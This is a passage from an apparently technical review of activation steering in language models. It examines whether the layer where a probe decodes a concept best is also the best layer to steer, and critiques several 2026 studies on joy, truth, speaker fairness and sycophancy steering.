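Marks and Tegmark trained probes on texts that made no factual claims and ended in either a very likely or an unlikely word. These probes were accurate on Spanish translations, where the probability LLaMA-2-70B gives a statement has a correlation of 0.95 with its truth. When the statements contain "not", the correlation is −0.89, because the model still gives the correct translation a high probability after "does not mean". On datasets like this, where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones, the probes did worse than chance. Training on statements where probability and truth disagree can help. For example, adding negated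 statements about cities to the training data made truth probes more accurate on other negated statements.

To explain how the model judges truth, we need evidence that it uses a direction and evidence of what that direction means, and a successful push may show only that the model uses it. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the mean difference between likely and unlikely texts scored 0.68 for making the model treat false statements as true, higher than the 0.58 for the mean difference between true and false statements about cities. For making the model treat true statements as false, the first scored only 0.27 and the second 0.89. Marks and Tegmark measured these effects only on the Spanish translations without "not", where truth and probability nearly coincide. Repeating the pushes on negated translations would separate the two. Separating truth from common belief would also require statements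 that are widely believed but false, which their datasets of simple, uncontroversial facts leave out.

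## Choosing the layer to steer

Steering a model requires choosing a layer as well as a direction, and many people pick the layer where a probe is most accurate. This assumes that information is easiest to change where it is easiest to decode. Several studies from 2026 tested this assumption by steering at many layers and comparing the results with the probe's accuracy at each layer.

### Joy in three multimodal models

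In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied three models that take in text, speech and images and produce text. For each layer, they computed a joy direction by taking the difference between the mean activations for joyful and neutral samples, then removing its components along the layer's top two principal components. They added this direction to the activations while the model answered 30 neutral prompts, scaling it to 12% of the length of each activation vector. A separate emotion classifier estimated the probability that each answer was joyful, and the score is the change in that probability.

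Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has 28 layers, numbered from 0, and the probe curve peaked at layer 27, the last one.

| Layers pushed | Change in joy score | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (probe peak) | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |

At the probe's best layer, steering with the joy direction did no better than steering with a random one. Wang and colleagues summarise the result as a 26-fold gap (0.549 divided by 0.021), but this ratio compares pushes at four layers with a push at one. If the activations at the four layers were equally long, the four pushes would add up to between 24% of that length (for perpendicular directions) and 48% (for identical ones), compared with 12% for the single push. The ratio is also unstable because its denominator is indistinguishable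 from zero. Subtracting the random control from each score would raise the ratio from 26 to more than 300.

Moving a single push from layer 27 to layer 18 adds 0.13 to the score, and pushing four layers instead of one adds another 0.40. Three quarters of the total gain therefore comes from pushing more layers, although Wang and colleagues attribute it mainly to the position of the push. The interval for layer 18 also just includes zero.

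Their sweep of all 28 layers is better evidence that position matters. With 20 prompts and five random seeds, the best single layer was 18 for joy (+0.194), 17 for anger (+0.079) and 20 for sadness (+0.040). Effects were near zero in the first six layers and the last three, so layer 27 was a poor choice even compared with steering the same number of layers elsewhere. When they steered two layers at a time, the strongest pairs, such as 14 and 18, were also in the middle and later layers. The probes behind the curve were trained on speech or images and tested on text, so the curve may not peak where emotion is easiest to decode from text alone.

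The next table compares the three models. The steering peaks are for single layers, averaged over emotions.

| Model | Number of layers | Probe peak | Steering peak | Correlation between the curves | Joy score, four layers pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 | +0.549 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 | +0.415 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 | +0.022 |

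In MiniCPM the order is reversed, and the probe peak comes before the steering peak. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to count the two curves as dissociated if their peaks were at least five layers apart or their correlation was below 0.30. All three models met the first criterion and none met the second. The positive correlations suggest that probe accuracy gives some information about where steering works, even though it did not peak at the layer where steering worked best.

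Wang and colleagues call the steering zone an architectural invariant, because all three steering peaks lie between 48% and 74% of the network's depth. But three depths picked at random would fall within a band that narrow about one time in six:

3 × 0.26² − 2 × 0.26³ ≈ 0.17

MiniCPM also provides doubtful support for the rule. Steering its layers 14, 18, 22 and 27 together had no detectable effect on joy, so its peak at layer 19 may be mostly noise.

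Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose the steering and detection layers separately for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They too found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection.

### How much computation is left

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to how much computation follows the push. A push at the last layer affects the next word only through the final normalisation and the output matrix, which turns activations into a score for every word. A push at layer 18 passes through nine more layers before reaching those steps.

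They supported this with the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to an earlier layer's activations. In Qwen, the word for the target emotion typically ranked around ten-thousandth until layer 23, where it jumped to the top. They conclude that steering works best at layers where the model already represents the emotion but has not yet selected a word.

They also proposed a formula for the steering effect at layer L:

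effect ∝ max(0, probe accuracy at L − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

The first factor requires the information to be decodable, and the second requires enough layers to remain. With θ and τ fitted separately to each model, the formula gives the right steering peak for Qwen and misses Phi-4's by one layer. This is weak support, since two parameters were fitted to a single number for each model. For MiniCPM, the formula predicts layer 10 instead of 19. No other θ and τ would help, because neither factor can be higher after the probe's peak than at it, so the formula cannot place the steering peak later than the probe peak.

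Late layers can be the best ones to steer when the desired output is a single known word. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) steered the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B towards answers such as "November" and measured how much the answer's probability rose. A logistic probe was over 93% accurate at every layer. The table shows the rise at the layer each method selected.

| Task | Full search | Probe's best layer | Logit lens's best layer | Second-to-last layer |
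|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a sequence | 0.350 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.130 | 0.120 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.034 | 0.084 | 0.066 |

The best layers were 22 to 24, and steering at the middle layer did almost nothing. The best depth probably differs so much between the two studies because a direction that already points at the right word in the output matrix needs little further processing, while a joyful tone has to influence many different words.

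The logit lens predicted the best layer well here, but always steering at the second-to-last layer did nearly as well. The logit lens also does not identify the best layer in every case. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined vectors that represent a task, such as putting a verb into the past tense. Some of these vectors steered the model from a very early layer, even though the logit lens did not reveal the answer at any intermediate layer.

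### When probes narrow the search

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, tried to make speech recognisers' error rates more even across groups of speakers. They steered recordings from a group with more errors towards a group with fewer, one layer at a time, and compared the benefit at each layer with probe accuracy. For sex or gender in the recogniser Whisper, the rank correlation between the two was 0.004. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 9 and the benefit of steering at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, another recogniser, the correlation was 0.64 and the peaks were at adjacent layers, 13 and 12.

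The result for Whisper is weaker evidence against probes than it looks. Whisper's error rates for men and women differed by only 0.76 percentage points before steering, and the clearest improvements were about 0.2 points. If the differences in improvement between layers are mostly noise, their correlation with probe accuracy will be near zero even if the probe is a good guide. HuBERT had more room to improve, with a gap of 9.9 points between teenagers and people in their forties, but steering lowered the teenagers' error rate by only 0.44 points in a follow-up run.

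The best case for using separability comes from Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*. They steered three language models towards five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, and ranked layers 10 to 31 by the discriminability index:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

To compute d′, they projected the training activations onto the mean difference. The m's are the averages of the two classes along that direction, and the s's are their standard deviations. Unlike a trained probe's accuracy, d′ measures separation along the direction used for steering, and it keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off. For Gaussian classes with equal spread, a boundary halfway between the averages classifies 99.4% of examples correctly when d′ is 5 and 99.99997% when it is 10.

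On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement. Trying the top three layers achieved 97%, with 15 steered runs instead of 110. For free text, computing the mean difference from activations averaged over the whole response gave 89% for the top layer and 100% for the top three. Using only the last token's activations gave 33% and 90%.

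Some individual results were much worse than the medians. In one free-text test on hallucination in Llama, steering raised the score from 0.28 to 0.60 at the best of the top three layers, but to 0.97 at the best layer overall. Hundia and colleagues did not compare their choice with three evenly spaced layers, which might also do well if many layers steer successfully. They had already excluded the first ten layers because earlier studies found them hard to steer.

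A flat probe curve is less useful for choosing a layer. In a sweep of ten depths by Sadeghi and Becker, the best probe's AUROC varied by at most 0.04 from three eighths of the depth onwards, for each concept and model. Over the same range in Llama, the mean difference's effect on truthfulness fell from 0.43 at layer 12 to 0.01 at layer 28. On such a plateau, small sampling errors can decide which layer has the highest accuracy. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports steering at layer 40, in the middle of an accuracy plateau, so that half the network remained to act on the change. This is a sensible starting point, but in Sadeghi and Becker's sweep, Qwen's sentiment responses were strongest at layer 28 of 32.

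### Pushes that fade

Steering at an earlier layer leaves more layers that can use the change, but also more that can undo it. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. Linear probes predicted the ratings about as well as possible at layer 9, so the researchers added the probe's weights at that layer alone, but the ratings did not change. Probes on later layers showed that the shift disappeared within a few layers. When the researchers steered several consecutive layers, the shift lasted to the output.

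The mean difference worked at a single layer, so the choice of layer was not the only problem. Bigelow and colleagues think later layers corrected the push along the probe's weights. But a push stays in the residual stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Probes on later layers read different directions, so they may have stopped detecting a push that was still there. Subtracting the unsteered activations from the steered ones at each layer would help tell the two explanations apart.

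Bourrel and colleagues observed a similar fading in the recogniser Wav2Vec2. After a push at layer 4, a probe on the next layer classified 99.9% of men's recordings as female, up from 8.1%. By the last layer, the share was 40.6% with the push and 39.7% without it, and the recogniser made slightly more errors with the push. In Whisper, the effect of a push along a sex or gender direction lasted. At the last layer, 96.5% of recordings were classified as the target group, compared with 5.1% without the push, but errors fell by only 0.24 percentage points. A probe can therefore help explain why a push failed, but researchers have to measure the output to know whether it worked.

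### Sweeping over layers

The layer to steer should be the one where steering works best on prompts that were not used to compute the direction. The choice can depend on how success is measured, because measures can disagree. Bajwa and Poesio compared changing how a model perceives a situation with changing how it behaves, and found that a direction can succeed at one and fail at the other. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge the answers to a larger set of prompts, the effect of the four-layer push towards joy was 0.25, less than half the effect measured with the emotion classifier on the original 30.

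Hundia and colleagues' design is worth copying because it uses separate examples for computing directions, for choosing the layer and strength, and for reporting results. Layer and strength need to be tested in combination, since the effect of strength can depend on the layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a benchmark in which stronger steering made the target concept more prominent at later layers, but at earlier layers the effect rose and then fell as strength increased.

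The sweep also needs enough prompts to separate the layers. The interval for layer 18 in Qwen extended about 0.16 either way with 30 prompts. Since its width shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, narrowing it to 0.05 would take about

30 × (0.16 / 0.05)² ≈ 300 prompts

If a full sweep takes too much compute, d′ or a probe curve can shorten the list of layers to test. Adding a few evenly spaced layers helps in case the ranking misses the best region, as the probe peak in MiniCPM might have done. A comparison of one layer with several is fairer if it also tests a stronger push at the single layer, since otherwise the effect of using more layers could be confused with the effect of a larger total push.

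Each layer needs its own controls, which are random directions of the same length as the steering direction. The steering effect should be compared with theirs rather than with zero, because random directions at four layers of Qwen lowered the joy score by 0.10. One control is not enough. With 19, a steering direction that was no better than random would beat them all only one time in 20.

A strong push can produce nonsense that a judge mistakes for a target behaviour such as hallucination. Hundia and colleagues therefore considered only combinations of layer and strength that gave more than 28 reasonably fluent responses out of 32. Effects on unrelated tasks also need checking. The four-layer push towards joy raised Qwen's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 5.6 to 8.4. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems went from 16% to 18%, though it was already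 so low that it had little room to fall.

Layers can be compared fairly by adjusting the steering strength at each one until the side effects are equal. The best layer is then the one with the largest effect on the target behaviour. If no layer has a clearly larger effect than its random controls while keeping side effects acceptable, the direction is not useful for steering that model, however accurate the probe is.
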